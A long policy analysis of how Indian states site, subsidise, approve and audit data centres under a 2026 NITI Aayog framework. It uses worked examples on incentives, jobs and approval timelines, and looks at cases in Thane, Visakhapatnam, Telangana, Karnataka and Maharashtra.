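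In *NGT seeks Centre's response to plea against clearance*, Thyagarajan (2026) reports a councillor's objections to a project 750 metres from a wildlife sanctuary. The councillor says the site is immediately uphill from a drinking-water reservoir and that excavation there could block seven streams. The councillor also argues that the project should have gone to the Union government for a stricter appraisal because it is so close to the sanctuary. In October the tribunal asked the Union government to respond. Whatever the tribunal decides about the project's category, a state that had mapped the reservoir's catchment as a red zone would have dealt with the risk to the reservoir before anyone allotted the land.

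Ready zones could weaken consultation. The 2006 rules also exempt projects inside approved industrial estates from consultation, so ending the exemption for buildings would not guarantee a hearing for a campus in such an estate. A state could avoid this by consulting residents when it designates the zone, while it can still choose another location.

### Why data centres gather in a few cities

Mumbai, Chennai, Delhi and Bengaluru had nearly 90% of India's data centre capacity, according to one 2025 count. The Mumbai region had 49% of operational capacity in July 2026, according to figures from Rubix Data Sciences in The Indian Express' *The rise against data centres*. Tripathi and colleagues report that Mumbai has nearly a quarter of the country's data centres by number. If the last two figures cover similar sites, the average data centre in Mumbai is about three times as large as the average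 elsewhere in India.

Undersea cables are a big part of the reason. They carry nearly all internet traffic between India and other continents, and more than 14 international cables come ashore in the Mumbai region. Operators that build data centres near the landing points don't have to pay for a long inland link to the cables.

Mumbai also attracts data centres because many of their customers are there, including India's main stock exchanges and many of its banks. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between Mumbai and Patna, about 1,500 kilometres apart, takes at least 15 milliseconds. People browsing a website won't notice that delay, but a bank that keeps two copies of its accounts in step has to wait for the second copy to confirm each change, so it usually wants the two sites within about 100 kilometres of each other. Once many companies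 are in one place, others come to connect to them cheaply.

This pull is weaker for some AI work. Training a model can take weeks, so 15 milliseconds makes no difference. Training campuses are therefore the best candidates for remote zones with plenty of wind and sun. New cables can also be built to where data centres are, and Google plans to land some at Visakhapatnam as part of its project there.

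States may not want to spread capacity out, though. Maharashtra's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, has set a target of putting 60% of India's data centres in the Mumbai region. NITI Aayog's checks could also favour established cities, because a ready zone must have fibre, but water stress and crowded substations count against those cities. NITI Aayog does not specify which of these factors should take priority.

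### Amazon's site in Thane

The siting checks might have changed Amazon's plan for a 422 MW data centre in Thane, with 193 diesel generators on 53 acres. A chemical company once used the land, and Amazon bought it from a property developer during the Covid pandemic. High-rise flats, small settlements and at least eight schools and hospitals surround the site, according to The Indian Express. A complex of about 3,000 flats shares a boundary wall with it.

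Hundreds of residents protested against Amazon's planned data centre near Mumbai in July 2026, and a local member of parliament called for a review (Senjo, 2026, *Mass protest erupts over Amazon's data centre plan near Mumbai*). The residents worry about water, power cuts, noise, heat and diesel smoke. More than 1,000 people living nearby say nobody consulted them (Hindustan Times, *Amazon is building a data centre*).

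In reply, Amazon cites its promises of water-free cooling and a dedicated grid connection, and says it will keep to the legal noise limits. It also points out that its environmental clearances are on a public government website.

Amazon has the better case on water. The site would use 125,000 litres of treated water a day from sewage works for landscaping and irrigation, equal to 0.4% of Thane's daily shortage of 31 million litres. The dedicated connection also partly addresses the worry about power cuts.

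The residents' concern about heat deserves more attention than it has had. At full load the site would give off almost 2,000 watts of heat per square metre, about twice as much as the midday sun delivers. A thermal study would estimate how much of this the neighbours would feel, which depends on the wind and on how high the exhaust rises. Residents have asked for such a study, a copy of the water agreement and a public meeting, according to NDTV's *Protests Erupt Over Amazon's Rs 45,000-Crore Thane Data Centre*. NITI Aayog's advice on consultation and water agreements would support the last two requests. But the reported list for community assessments leaves out waste heat, and includes heat only as a hazard to the data centre.

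The site would have had most trouble with land use. An official told The Indian Express that most other data centres in the region are in existing industrial areas with few homes nearby, and that Thane would need extra precautions. A state using NITI Aayog's checks could have marked the plot as a red zone because it conflicts with housing. Because there are flats right beside the campus wall, the state would also have asked where the campus could expand over the next 10 to 15 years.

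The opposition politician Aaditya Thackeray has asked the state to halt the project until Kakodkar's panel reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Aaditya demands stay on Thane data centre*. He also asked why the project could not move to a "red-category" industrial area. India's pollution-control system uses red for the most polluting industries, so a red-category area is meant for them, almost the opposite of NITI Aayog's red zone. Moving the project would have been much easier before Amazon bought the land.

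## Economic value and incentives: counting benefits net of state support

A campus on a good site, with enough power and water, can still cost a state more than it brings in. NITI Aayog therefore asks states to work out a project's "net economic contribution" (a phrase Raj quotes from the framework), meaning what the state gains from the project minus the support it gives. Rediff's *Why NITI Aayog Wants Data Centres Treated As Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) reports that NITI Aayog wants data centre growth to produce public value that states can measure.

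According to The Indian Express, a state would put a separate price on each kind of support:

- Land: the gap between the market price and what the developer pays.
- Electricity: any discount per kilowatt-hour, multiplied by the campus's consumption.
- Infrastructure: roads, pipes and substations the state builds for the project at its own expense.
- Duties: taxes the state waives or refunds, such as stamp duty on property transfers and electricity duty on power use.
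- Capital subsidy: cash, usually a percentage of what the company spends on buildings or machinery.

Pricing each kind of support separately is useful because some of it is hard to see. A capital subsidy appears in the state's budget, but a discount on land usually doesn't. The state would then compare the total cost of its support with the project's tax revenue, which is the only benefit that goes to the treasury, and with its jobs, local procurement, research and training.

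### Where the announced money goes

Much of the money invested in a data centre may never reach the state, although politicians usually promote these projects by the size of the investment. KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) forecasts that companies will spend about $90 billion building data centres in India by 2035. The table gives KPMG's breakdown of that spending and its view of how much India can supply domestically.

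| Part of construction | Share of cost | Indian supply |
|---|---|---|
| Design and construction | 30% | High for building work, while foreign firms dominate design |
| Cooling | 27% | High for cooling towers, but liquid cooling is almost all imported |
| Power equipment on site | 20% | Low but rising |
| Power infrastructure outside the site | 13% | High for transformers, low for batteries |
| Network | 5% | High for fibre, low for active equipment |
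| Security | 5% | Moderate to high |

India imports 60 to 70% of the high-value components, by KPMG's estimate.

The breakdown leaves out servers and chips, which can cost far more than the building. KPMG puts construction in Mumbai at $6.6 per watt, so the example campus would cost $660 million to build, or about 5,800 crore rupees at 88 rupees to the dollar. If the owner filled it with 100,000 AI chips at an assumed $25,000 each, the chips would cost another 22,000 crore rupees.

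Suppose the owner announces an investment of 10,000 crore rupees, enough for the buildings and a first batch of servers. If Indian firms did all the design, construction and outside power work and supplied 35% of everything else in the buildings, they would receive about 3,650 crore. Most of the rest would pay for imports. Some of the 3,650 crore would also leave the state, for example if the transformers came from Gujarat.

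Some announced projects take years to start. Bizz Buzz, a business news site, reported that an Adani subsidiary had still not begun work on a 300 MW data centre and other facilities in Visakhapatnam. The foundation ceremony for the ₹21,844 crore project took place in 2023.

The announced investment can also differ from the figure in official papers. Google raised its announced investment in Visakhapatnam from $10 billion to $15 billion, but the state's incentive order refers to 87,520 crore rupees, or about $10 billion, according to The Week's *Google's Raiden Infotech to get Rs 22 000 cr as incentives* (2025).

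### One campus, several answers

Suppose that over ten years the state gives the example campus the support in this table and collects 900 crore rupees in taxes and charges it has not waived. The figures are invented and undiscounted.

| Item | Crore rupees over ten years |
|---|---|
| Land discount | −150 |
| Duty exemptions | −600 |
| Capital subsidy | −500 |
| State revenue | +900 |
| **Net of state support** | **−350** |
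| Local value added | +500 |
| **Net including local value added** | **+150** |

The 10,000 crore investment is not counted as a benefit, because it is the company's money and the state gains only from the results of that spending.

Local value added means the wages and profits that people and firms in the state earn from the campus. A state has good reason to count it, because its government is supposed to benefit residents as well as the treasury. But the treasury can't use those wages to pay for a subsidy, and some of the workers would have earned similar money elsewhere.

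The 600 crore in duty exemptions is just as debatable. If the campus would have gone to another state without them, the host state would never have collected those duties, and the campus leaves its treasury 900 − 150 − 500 = 250 crore better off. If the campus would have come anyway, the state gave away all 1,250 crore of support for nothing. Only the company knows whether it would have come anyway, and it has good reason not to disclose this.

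If the exemptions end after ten years, the state's revenue rises from 90 crore a year to 150 crore, and it recovers its 350 crore loss within three years. But the state provides the land and the subsidy early and collects taxes gradually. If it pays for both at the start, discounting later amounts at 8% a year increases the ten-year loss to about 450 crore.

The electricity tariff could outweigh all of this. A discount of 1 rupee per kilowatt-hour would cost about 123 crore a year at full load, more than the state's annual revenue in the example. But if the campus paid the usual industrial premium of 2 to 4 rupees above the cost of supply, a state-owned DISCOM would gain at least 2,450 crore over ten years.

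KPMG says data centres have an economic multiplier of 2.5 to 3, through ancillary industries, services and employment. Applying that multiplier to the 500 crore of local value would turn the loss of 350 crore into a gain of 900 to 1,150 crore. Such multipliers usually don't subtract what the same workers and suppliers would have produced without the project.

NITI Aayog's framework doesn't appear to settle any of this. Accounts of it list the kinds of support and benefit but mention no formula, time period or rule for waived duties. Since the benefits include jobs and procurement, NITI Aayog probably intends the wider count, which gives plus 150 crore here. A state could avoid some of the argument by publishing the treasury's result and the local value separately, along with what it assumes the company would have done without support.

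### Jobs per megawatt

Jobs would make up much of the local value, but the evidence on how many a data centre creates is poor. For Google's 1 GW project in Visakhapatnam, Particle News, a news-summary site, cites projections of about 6,000 direct and 30,000 indirect jobs. The state government projected 188,220 direct and indirect jobs a year in a press release, according to TelecomTalk. KPMG estimates that India has about 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity and that the data-centre value chain now employs a million people across the country.

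| Estimate | What it covers | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Particle News, Google project | Direct jobs | 6 |
| Particle News, Google project | Direct and indirect jobs | 36 |
| State press release, Google project | Direct and indirect jobs, including construction | 188 |
| KPMG, all of India | Jobs across the value chain | about 530 |

Only the figure in the first row approximates the number of people who might work permanently at the site. It is also the most weakly sourced, because Particle News attributes it only to unnamed officials and reports.

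The state's jobs figure comes from the consultancy Access Partnership and Google's own modelling. It is an average for 2028 to 2032, and many of the construction jobs will end when the building work is finished. The same release forecasts that the project will add 10,518 crore rupees a year to the state's output, or about 560,000 rupees per job. KPMG puts an Indian software engineer's salary at about $20,000, roughly three times that output per job, so most of these jobs can't be in engineering.

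KPMG also expects nine million jobs in ten years. Given its forecast of 16 to 18 GW by 2035, that is about as many jobs per megawatt as today. KPMG may simply have scaled jobs with capacity, but a campus that doubles in size doesn't need twice as many guards or network technicians.

None of these figures is a count of staff at working data centres. Maharashtra or Tamil Nadu could produce one from payroll records at their existing sites, separating permanent staff from construction crews.

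At six jobs per megawatt, the example campus would employ 600 people. If they earned an average of 600,000 rupees a year, their wages would total 360 crore rupees over ten years, most of the 500 crore of local value in the example. The state's support would be about 2.1 crore rupees per job.

### What states offer now

Andhra Pradesh has recently offered much more support than in the example. The table compares the state's terms for Google with those for Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, as reported in The Week's *Andhra govt clears over 800 acres* (2026). State GST is the state's share of India's goods and services tax.

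| | Google, October 2025 | Reliance, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, crore rupees | 87,520 | 100,000 |
| Land | 25% off 480 acres | 25% off 854 acres |
| Stamp duty | Full exemption | Full exemption |
| Capital subsidy | 10% of plant and machinery | 6% of machinery and equipment, up to 4,500 crore |
| State GST | Refund on construction, up to 2,245 crore | Refund on construction and leasing |

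Google's incentives are capped at a total of 22,002 crore rupees, a quarter of the investment. At the same rate, the hypothetical campus would get 2,500 crore, twice the support assumed in the example. If Google's project creates 6,000 direct jobs, the state could pay up to 3.7 crore for each.

The GST refund also affects the benefits side of the calculation. A state might list the tax on construction as a benefit of the project, but if it refunds that tax, it gains no revenue.

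Google also gets 1 rupee off each kilowatt-hour of electricity for up to 15 years. The last five years depend on Google meeting its investment and capacity milestones, according to ETV Bharat's *Andhra Pradesh Offers Rs 22,000 Crore Incentives To Google's Raiden Infotech* (2025). This condition resembles the conditional payments NITI Aayog recommends, but it may have little effect. The discount is capped at 4,800 crore rupees in total, which a site drawing 1 GW would use up in about five and a half years. Any average draw above 550 MW over the first ten years would exhaust it before the condition applied. The extension would therefore be worth something only if the site grew slowly, in which case Google might well miss the milestones.

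Both milestones also measure size, so a site could meet them with few local staff and heavy water use. According to Particle News, the package includes cheaper water, which would give the company less reason to save water.

Other states use some of the same tools. KPMG reports that Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu offer land and stamp duty subsidies of 25 to 50%. Telangana's 2016 policy offers subsidised land and rebates on building fees. A developer receives most of this support before its servers use any power, so the state has little left to withhold if the campus delivers less than expected.

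### The tax holiday to 2047

KPMG lists the main conditions of the Union's tax holiday for foreign cloud companies:

- The Union government must formally approve the foreign company.
- An Indian company must own the data centre, and MeitY must approve it.
- The foreign company can't own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure.
- Indian customers must buy the service through an Indian reseller.

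The Indian data centre and the reseller still pay tax on their own income. If the data centre belongs to the same group as the foreign company, the two could agree on a low price and leave little profit in India. The rules address this with a "safe harbour", under which the tax authorities accept a margin of 15% on the data centre's costs. A data centre with costs of 1,000 crore rupees a year would charge 1,150 crore and pay tax on 150 crore. At a tax rate of 25%, India would collect about 38 crore.

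KPMG's list of conditions for the tax holiday includes none on jobs, efficiency, water or local purchases, although MeitY's 2025 draft had made its tax exemption depend partly on jobs and PUE. The government argues that the holiday will bring foreign investment and jobs, as commerce minister Piyush Goyal said in February in a government press release carried by TaxGuru (2026). Goyal was launching another report by the Frontier Tech Hub. Eight months later, the Hub advised states to pay only for results.

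A state calculating its own net contribution would probably leave out the tax holiday. The holiday reduces income tax that the Union collects and shares with all the states, so the host state bears only a small part of the cost. Even if every state did this calculation correctly, the sum of their results would overstate the national gain.

### Passive and active businesses

NITI Aayog wants states to distinguish passive data-centre businesses from active ones. Gupta lists colocation and powered shells as passive. A powered shell is a finished building with electricity and network connections, which the tenant fits out itself. Active businesses sell computing as cloud services, rented AI chips, or managed hosting, in which the operator runs the servers for its customers.

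An active business can earn much more from each megawatt than a landlord. KPMG puts India's data-centre rental market at $1.7 billion in the 2026 financial year, or about $0.9 million per megawatt. Chopra's figure for American AI data centres is $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, more than ten times as high. Much of the difference pays for chips that soon become obsolete, but some could pay for software and research. At the framework's launch, Abhay Karandikar called for stronger domestic research, closer ties between companies and universities, and Indian participation across data-centre technology, according to EdexLive. A company that designs and runs computing services can contribute more to these goals than a landlord can.

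However, those benefits may not go to the state that hosts the servers. Engineers can run a cloud service from another city or country. KPMG reports that the IndiaAI Mission, a Union programme, offers AI chips to Indian users at $0.76 an hour, against $3 to $5 internationally. A start-up in Pune gains just as much if the chips are in Chennai. The low price also comes from a public subsidy, and a private chip-rental company would not offer the same discount unless someone paid for it.

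The labels are also hard to apply, because one campus can contain both kinds of business. Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam* reports that Andhra Pradesh approved the transfer of 480 acres for Google's project to an Adani company, and that Google's subsidiary asked the state to let its partners receive the incentives too. If Adani owns the buildings and Google runs the cloud, the state could classify the project as passive or active, depending on which company it considers. The tax holiday encourages this arrangement because it bars the foreign cloud company from owning the data centre.

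A colocation site may also house Indian banks and software firms that do valuable work on their own servers. If active businesses received higher subsidies, the site's owner could install a few racks of AI chips for rent and claim to run an active business.

Gupta says states should use the distinction "when comparing their economic contribution", which is weaker than advising them to favour active businesses. Comparison seems the better use, because a state that wants skilled work can pay for it directly. Business Standard reports that MeitY's 2025 draft would have encouraged eligible companies to set up an AI development centre or a global capability centre (an office where a multinational does technical and support work), preferably in the same city as the data centre. A state could count the staff in such an office without classifying the servers.

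### Paying by milestone

Hindustan Times reports that the framework recommends that states pay only for measurable outcomes. A state would release incentives in stages as a company commissioned its buildings, obtained renewable power, met its energy and water efficiency targets (PUE and WUE), hired people and bought from Indian suppliers. Companies would report their progress, and the state could suspend payments if they missed their commitments. Each state would set the targets and the conditions for suspension.

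Suppose the state splits its 500 crore capital subsidy for the example campus into 50 crore for commissioning each of the four phases and 75 crore for meeting each of the targets on renewable power, efficiency, jobs and procurement. The owner builds two phases and meets only the renewable power and efficiency targets, so it gets 100 + 150 = 250 crore. But the state meant the 75 crore for efficiency to reward an efficient 100 MW campus, and this one has 50 MW. If the state had also divided the target payments by phase, the owner would get 100 + 75 = 175 crore.

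Commissioning is the easiest milestone to check because a meter shows whether a phase is drawing power. But it is the least useful milestone to tie incentives to, because a company that has paid for a building already wants to open it.

Efficiency targets need more care because a half-empty data centre tends to have a poor PUE. Some of its cooling, lighting and electrical losses continue however few servers are running, so a state that tested PUE in the first year could penalise an efficient building for filling up slowly. States would also have to set PUE and WUE targets together, since dry cooling improves WUE but worsens PUE.

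The main decision in measuring jobs is whom to count. Security and cleaning staff often work for contractors, and leaving them out would understate employment. Including construction workers would overstate it for a few years. Domestic procurement can also be overstated, because an Indian distributor can import a chiller and resell it on an Indian invoice. A state would have to determine how much of the price went to work done in India.

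A state can suspend incentives only while it still owes the company something. Andhra Pradesh will pay Reliance's capital subsidy in ten equal instalments, so it will have money to withhold for years if the agreement allows it. It can't suspend a land discount after the sale. To recover the discount, it would need a repayment clause, preferably backed by a bank guarantee.

The agreement should also cover delays that are the state's fault. If the transmission utility finishes a substation a year late, the third phase of the example campus will miss its commissioning date even if the owner has done everything right. Companies would give little weight to an incentive they could lose this way, so the state would have to offer more to get the same effect.

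### If one state tightens its terms

A state that followed this advice alone could lose the project to a neighbour that asked for less. KPMG puts construction costs at $6.5 per watt in Visakhapatnam, $6.6 in Mumbai and $11.4 in Johor, a Malaysian state that also attracts data centres. For 100 MW, building in Visakhapatnam instead of Johor saves about 4,300 crore rupees, more than three times the 1,250 crore of support in the example, while building there instead of in Mumbai saves only 88 crore. Power prices, taxes and customers matter too, but on these figures state incentives are more likely to decide which Indian state gets a campus than whether India gets one.

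For the country as a whole, much of this bidding would then be a transfer from the states to the companies. Each state still has a reason to bid. If the example campus is worth 150 crore to the state after support, the state gives up that amount by losing it, and a minister misses the chance to announce the investment.

NITI Aayog argues that states should compete on readiness. In The Tribune's *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to link incentives*, Debjani Ghosh said that data centres worldwide could need 90 GW within three to four years and put the gap between their demand and the available supply at about 50 GW. If power is that scarce, a state that can connect a campus on time offers something more valuable than cheap land.

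The value of a reliable connection date depends on the business. At American AI prices, a year's delay to one 25 MW phase would cost its owner at least 2,200 crore rupees in revenue, well over the 1,250 crore of support. At India's average rent, the same delay would cost a colocation company about 200 crore. A company selling AI computing should therefore accept stricter terms in exchange for a reliable connection date, while a colocation company might prefer the subsidy.

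Some evidence suggests that readiness attracts investors. State Bank of India's *Data Centres in India* links the concentration of capacity in Mumbai, Noida, Hyderabad and Chennai to stable power, undersea cable landings and active state governments. KPMG says new projects are moving to smaller cities because of available land, state incentives and better access to power. Neither source separates the effect of incentives from that of the other factors.

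Andhra Pradesh competes on both, so it doesn't settle the question either. Its IT minister, Nara Lokesh, said an advisory council would guide "policy, power and permissions" to make Visakhapatnam India's most competitive location, according to Lokmat Times. The state is targeting 6,000 MW by 2030. Its capital subsidy fell from 10% for Google to 6% for Reliance seven months later, which may mean a state with one large project needs to pay less for the next. But these are only two deals, and Reliance may have had other reasons to choose the state.

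States also differ in bargaining power. Maharashtra has undersea cables, banks and about half of India's capacity, so it could probably attach strict milestones to its incentives and lose few projects. An inland state with no established market has less leverage, and if it tightened its terms before other states did, it would have to attract projects almost entirely with its grid and the speed of its approvals. The Union government could help by attaching performance conditions to the tax holiday, since companies could not avoid those by moving to another state.

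## Approvals, audits and what makes states and companies comply

A state that wants to attract data centres through readiness has to decide on applications quickly as well as build substations. NITI Aayog recommends a "time-bound end-to-end digital single-window mechanism", as quoted by Raj, which is a website where a developer would obtain all its clearances. States would also publish an approval matrix, a table listing each clearance, the authority that grants it, the indicative processing time, the fee and how to escalate a stalled application.

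### An application's route through the single window

The owner of the example campus would submit its documents once, and the portal would send them to every office concerned. Hindustan Times reports that the system would also track clearances, so the owner could see which office still had to decide. The matrix below is a made-up example and leaves out fees.

| Clearance | Authority | Time | Can start after |
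|---|---|---|---|
| Change of land use | District administration | 45 days | Application |
| Building permit | Local planning body | 30 days | Change of land use |
| Grid feasibility | DISCOM and state transmission utility | 60 days | Application |
| Water allocation | Water resources department | 90 days | Application |
| Environmental clearance | State environmental authority | 105 days | Water allocation |

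If each office waited for the one before it, the owner would need 330 days. If each started as early as the last column allows, the final clearance would arrive after 90 + 105 = 195 days, even with no official working faster. The matrix also shows where extra staff would help. Deciding on water 30 days sooner would bring the final date forward by 30 days, but issuing the building permit in a day would not change it.

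States would not have to compile the list of clearances from nothing, because TRAI (2022) annexed an illustrative one to its recommendations.

A portal has less effect on steps outside the state's control. The environmental authority works under Union rules, which a state can't change. Companies have also told MeitY that rights of way for fibre and power lines take a long time to secure, according to *Data centre industry presses MeitY for fixed approval timelines*. Landowners' objections to pylons have no set processing time.

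Many states already have a single window, and the Union runs a National Single Window System. EY regards that system as real progress but wants standard deadlines for land, power, connectivity and construction. In August 2025, Computer Weekly's *India revives national datacentre policy amid AI push* contrasted fast clearances in Maharashtra with delays in Tamil Nadu, where land rules are stricter. Faster clearance isn't necessarily better, since Amazon's neighbours in Thane, Maharashtra, would have preferred stricter scrutiny of the land.

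Because the times in the matrix are only "indicative", an office that missed one would not necessarily break a rule. The owner would have to escalate the case, perhaps to the energy secretary if the grid study was late. Some single-window systems treat an application as approved if an official doesn't respond in time. The coverage of the framework mentions no such provision, and it would be a bad fit, since a campus could then pass the power check without an engineer having reviewed it.

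NITI Aayog wants the speed of approval to depend on infrastructure readiness. Gupta describes this as a shift from investment-led approvals to verified readiness. A project would get quick approval by showing that it had power and water, protected existing users and brought public value. The substation and catchment can support the first two phases of the example campus, so a state could approve those quickly and hold back the other two. A quick refusal would also be useful if the developer received it before buying the land.

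### The record of readiness gaps

For whatever is missing, Rediff reports, a state would record the gap, the entity responsible and a completion date. The record for the third phase of the example campus might look like this:

| Gap | Responsible body | Completion date |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir for summer water | Campus owner | June 2028 |
| Second road for emergency vehicles | Local body | December 2028 |
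| Substation upgrade | State transmission utility | March 2029 |

The third phase can't open before March 2029, when the last gap closes, and a delay to an earlier item could postpone it further. If the owner finished the reservoir in October 2028 instead of June, the reservoir would miss the monsoon and hold little water for the following May. The third phase would then have to wait for the rains in June 2029, even if the substation were ready.

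The record works best if it names one office for each gap. If it named both the DISCOM and the transmission utility for the substation, each could blame the other. It should probably also show whether the office has the money, because a utility can agree to a date without having a budget for the transformer.

A developer that falls behind can lose incentives, but the coverage mentions no penalty for a public body that misses its deadline. Publishing missed deadlines would put some pressure on public bodies, since lenders, residents and opposition politicians could see which office was late. NITI Aayog wants states to publish the approval matrix, but it is unclear from the reports whether it also wants them to publish missed deadlines.

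### The central audit

According to The Indian Express, the framework proposes a centralised audit, with MeitY as the lead ministry, to verify compliance and check that operators keep their commitments after approval. The audits would be periodic, but the reports don't specify the interval, any penalty, or whether MeitY's own staff or private auditors would visit the sites.

The commitments would presumably be those that states attach to incentives, such as commissioning dates, renewable power, efficiency, jobs and local purchases. An auditor could check some of these from electricity bills and payroll records, but others need a site visit. Efficiency is one of these, because the reported PUE depends on where the owner measures IT energy. At full load, the example campus uses 1,226 million kilowatt-hours a year, of which 876 million reach the IT equipment, so its PUE is 1.40. Suppose 5% of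 the power is lost between the input of the battery system and the servers. If the owner measured IT energy at that input, it would count 922 million kilowatt-hours and report a PUE of 1.33, even though the campus would be no more efficient.

A good reason to give this job to the Union is that a chief minister who laid a project's foundation stone has little to gain from announcing that it missed its targets. A central auditor could also measure every campus in the same way, which would make states comparable. But MeitY isn't neutral, because it has spent six years drafting policies to attract data centres. The Comptroller and Auditor General, India's public auditor, is more independent and can already examine whether a state paid its subsidies properly. However, it usually audits the government's accounts and doesn't normally inspect a company's meters.

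India does not license data centres, so MeitY would have no licence to revoke after a bad audit. The findings would matter mainly where a state had agreed to act on them, for instance through a clause that suspends incentive payments. The auditor would also need a contract or a law that gives it the right to enter the site.

NITI Aayog says the framework does not add a layer of regulation. Whether that is true of the audit depends on which companies have to submit to it. If it applies only to those that accept public money and agree to inspection, NITI Aayog can fairly describe it as a check that they are meeting the terms they accepted. If it applies to every operator, it is regulation and needs a legal basis. Published coverage refers to operators in general and doesn't settle which is the case.

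Before the framework came out, MeitY was preparing an India-specific certification scheme. Companies objected that it would repeat global standards and make them comply twice, according to Outlook Business' *Government to Press Ahead with India-Specific Data-Centre Certification Despite Industry Pushback*. Officials replied that uniform norms would streamline state rules, but had not decided whether certification would be mandatory. Smaller operators may object less. Industry participants told Storyboard18 that small and mid-sized companies would benefit from fixed standards, while hyperscalers usually follow their own frameworks. MeitY could reduce the burden by using the same measurements for certification and audit.

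### Which recommendations can bind anyone

NITI Aayog can't make a state follow its advice. A state that wants to bind a developer can write a condition into a land allotment, a water agreement or an incentive order. Only a regulator's order or a government rule made under a law can bind every data centre, including those whose developers seek nothing from the state. The table sorts six of the recommendations by the route that suits each best.

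| Recommendation | Status or route | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30-year water balance | Advice to the state | A decision by the state to do the study |
| Published approval matrix | Advice to the state | A decision by the state to publish it |
| Incentives paid by milestone | Contract condition | An incentive order and a signed agreement |
| Treated wastewater for cooling | Contract condition | A clause in the water agreement or land allotment |
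| Shared cost of grid upgrades | Legal duty | An order from the state electricity regulator |
| Demand response at every site above 20 MW | Legal duty | The grid code or national connection standards |

Some recommendations can take more than one of these routes. A state can make using treated wastewater a condition of its contract with one campus, or a government could require it of all campuses, as the Union's 2016 electricity tariff policy did for thermal power plants within 50 kilometres of a sewage treatment plant.

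Contracts are the quickest way to get companies to comply, but a state needs something to offer in return. Amazon bought its Thane plot from a property developer, so Maharashtra could not attach conditions to the sale. A state government can also renegotiate a contract later, and people living near a data centre generally can't sue to enforce an agreement they never signed.

Andhra Pradesh announced a 70% renewable energy rule for data centres in September 2026, three weeks before NITI Aayog released the framework, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP Sets 70% Renewable Energy Rule for Data Centres, Addresses Water Concerns* (2026). If the state writes the rule into incentive agreements, it would bind only companies that want the incentives, whereas a regulator's order could also cover companies that don't.

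The Electricity Act of 2003 requires a DISCOM to supply customers who ask, but lets it wait for a new substation if the supply requires one. NITI Aayog's rule on releasing load in stages therefore goes little beyond what the law already allows. The duty to supply also limits what a DISCOM can do about the framework's other pillars. It probably couldn't refuse power to a campus over a poor water plan, so the state would have to stop that project through a different office.

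The Union could also act without a new law by amending the 2006 environmental clearance rules, which it issued under the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986. It could add a threshold in megawatts or require public consultation. It has less power over water and land, which are largely state matters.

Courts could also impose duties, since judges can order a state to carry out a study that NITI Aayog can only recommend. A public-interest case about data centres was pending in the Andhra Pradesh High Court in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Is India’s data centre boom at a crossroads?*.

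### What states have done since October 2026

There is no public report of a state adopting the framework by 5 December 2026, just over seven weeks after its release. Several states are working on similar ideas, but most of that work began before the framework was released.

Telangana's plans come closest. On 4 December the Telugu newspaper Sakshi described the state's draft data-centre policy for 2027 to 2031 in *గ్రీన్ ఎనర్జీతో డిజిటల్ విప్లవం*, an article that doesn't mention NITI Aayog. The state would prepare clusters with clear land titles, substations, treated water, fibre and roads before companies invest. It would issue site and power feasibility clearances in these clusters within 30 days, and handle all permits and incentive claims through a single window.

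Thirty days is very little time to study a 140 MW load from scratch, but it is realistic if engineers have already studied the cluster's grid, as a ready zone is meant to ensure.

The incentives follow NITI Aayog's advice only in part. A data centre that gets at least 51% of its power from renewable sources would receive 1 rupee per kilowatt-hour for ten years in rural areas, half that on the urban fringe, and nothing inside Hyderabad's outer ring road. In a rural cluster, the example campus could collect about 1,230 crore rupees at full load, nearly as much as all the support assumed for it earlier. The payment rewards a measurable result, but Sakshi mentions no jobs or water-use targets that a company would have to meet to receive it.

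Telangana plans to present the draft to investors at a summit from 7 to 9 December. Deputy Chief Minister Mallu Bhatti Vikramarka gave the state's current capacity as 300 MW and its goal as 5 GW by 2029, according to *Bhatti* in The New Indian Express. The increase of 4.7 GW is almost three times India's current capacity. Officials who have to meet that goal may find it hard to refuse approval within 30 days.

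Karnataka issued its own data centre policy before the framework came out. Kava and Karunakaran report in *Karnataka’s new data centre policy puts water, energy in focus* that the policy aims to make the state the "Sustainable Data Centre Hub of India". It encourages sites to meet PUE and WUE benchmarks but does not require them to.

On 25 November, Karnataka's IT minister, Priyank Kharge, described a plan much like a check on a ready zone, according to Hindustan Times' *Karnataka plans India’s first sustainable data centre at Mangaluru’s Tannirbhavi*. Experts will assess 20 acres at Tannirbhavi, on the coast near Mangaluru, before the state offers the land to investors. A white paper will set out the site's advantages, constraints and prospects over the next 20 years.

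The land has a nine-metre-wide access road and is about 50 metres from the sea, so NITI Aayog's advice on future flood risk would be hard to meet there. The early look has already been useful at another proposed site, in Udupi, which officials now think may be forest land.

Maharashtra has been the most active state, largely because of public opposition, and it took two steps before the framework came out. On 25 June its industries minister, Uday Samant, announced the panel under Anil Kakodkar after a legislator raised concerns about water, energy, noise and jobs (Prokerala, *Maharashtra plans expert panel to assess environmental impact of data centres*, 2026). Samant also said the state wanted 30 to 40 GW of capacity, around 20 times India's present total. In September, Gajara (2026) reported in *Maharashtra To Soon Have A Data Centre Policy* that the state pollution board and the engineering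 institute IIT Bombay were drafting procedures on zoning, environmental effects and resource use.

On 28 October, two weeks after the framework's release, Maharashtra Chief Minister Devendra Fadnavis said the state was preparing policies and a list of frequently asked questions to "educate people" about data centres, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Preparing FAQs On Data Centres, Educating People On Their Benefits*. The answers would cover water, electricity and the effect of heat on the neighbourhood. This information is useful, but it does not replace consulting residents while the site can still change.

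On 21 November Fadnavis announced a company to supply water to industries and data centres, partly from treated wastewater. Bordoloi (2026), in *Problem isn't Data Centres; It’s Lack of Clear, Specific Rules*, sees the company and the expert panel as an attempt to set limits before investment grows so large that refusing it becomes politically difficult. Maharashtra may have acted late, as 12 new projects already hold letters of intent.

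Companies choosing between states can still consult rankings that reward states for offering generous terms. S&P Global's *How Indian states are reshaping the data center landscape* (2026), published on 23 October, presents an index of 19 policies in 11 states, with Telangana first. States score points for cheaper electricity, for help with land, capital and day-to-day operations, and for rules that make business easier. It is not clear that a state would rank higher for carrying out a careful water balance.

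### The central policy announced the same day

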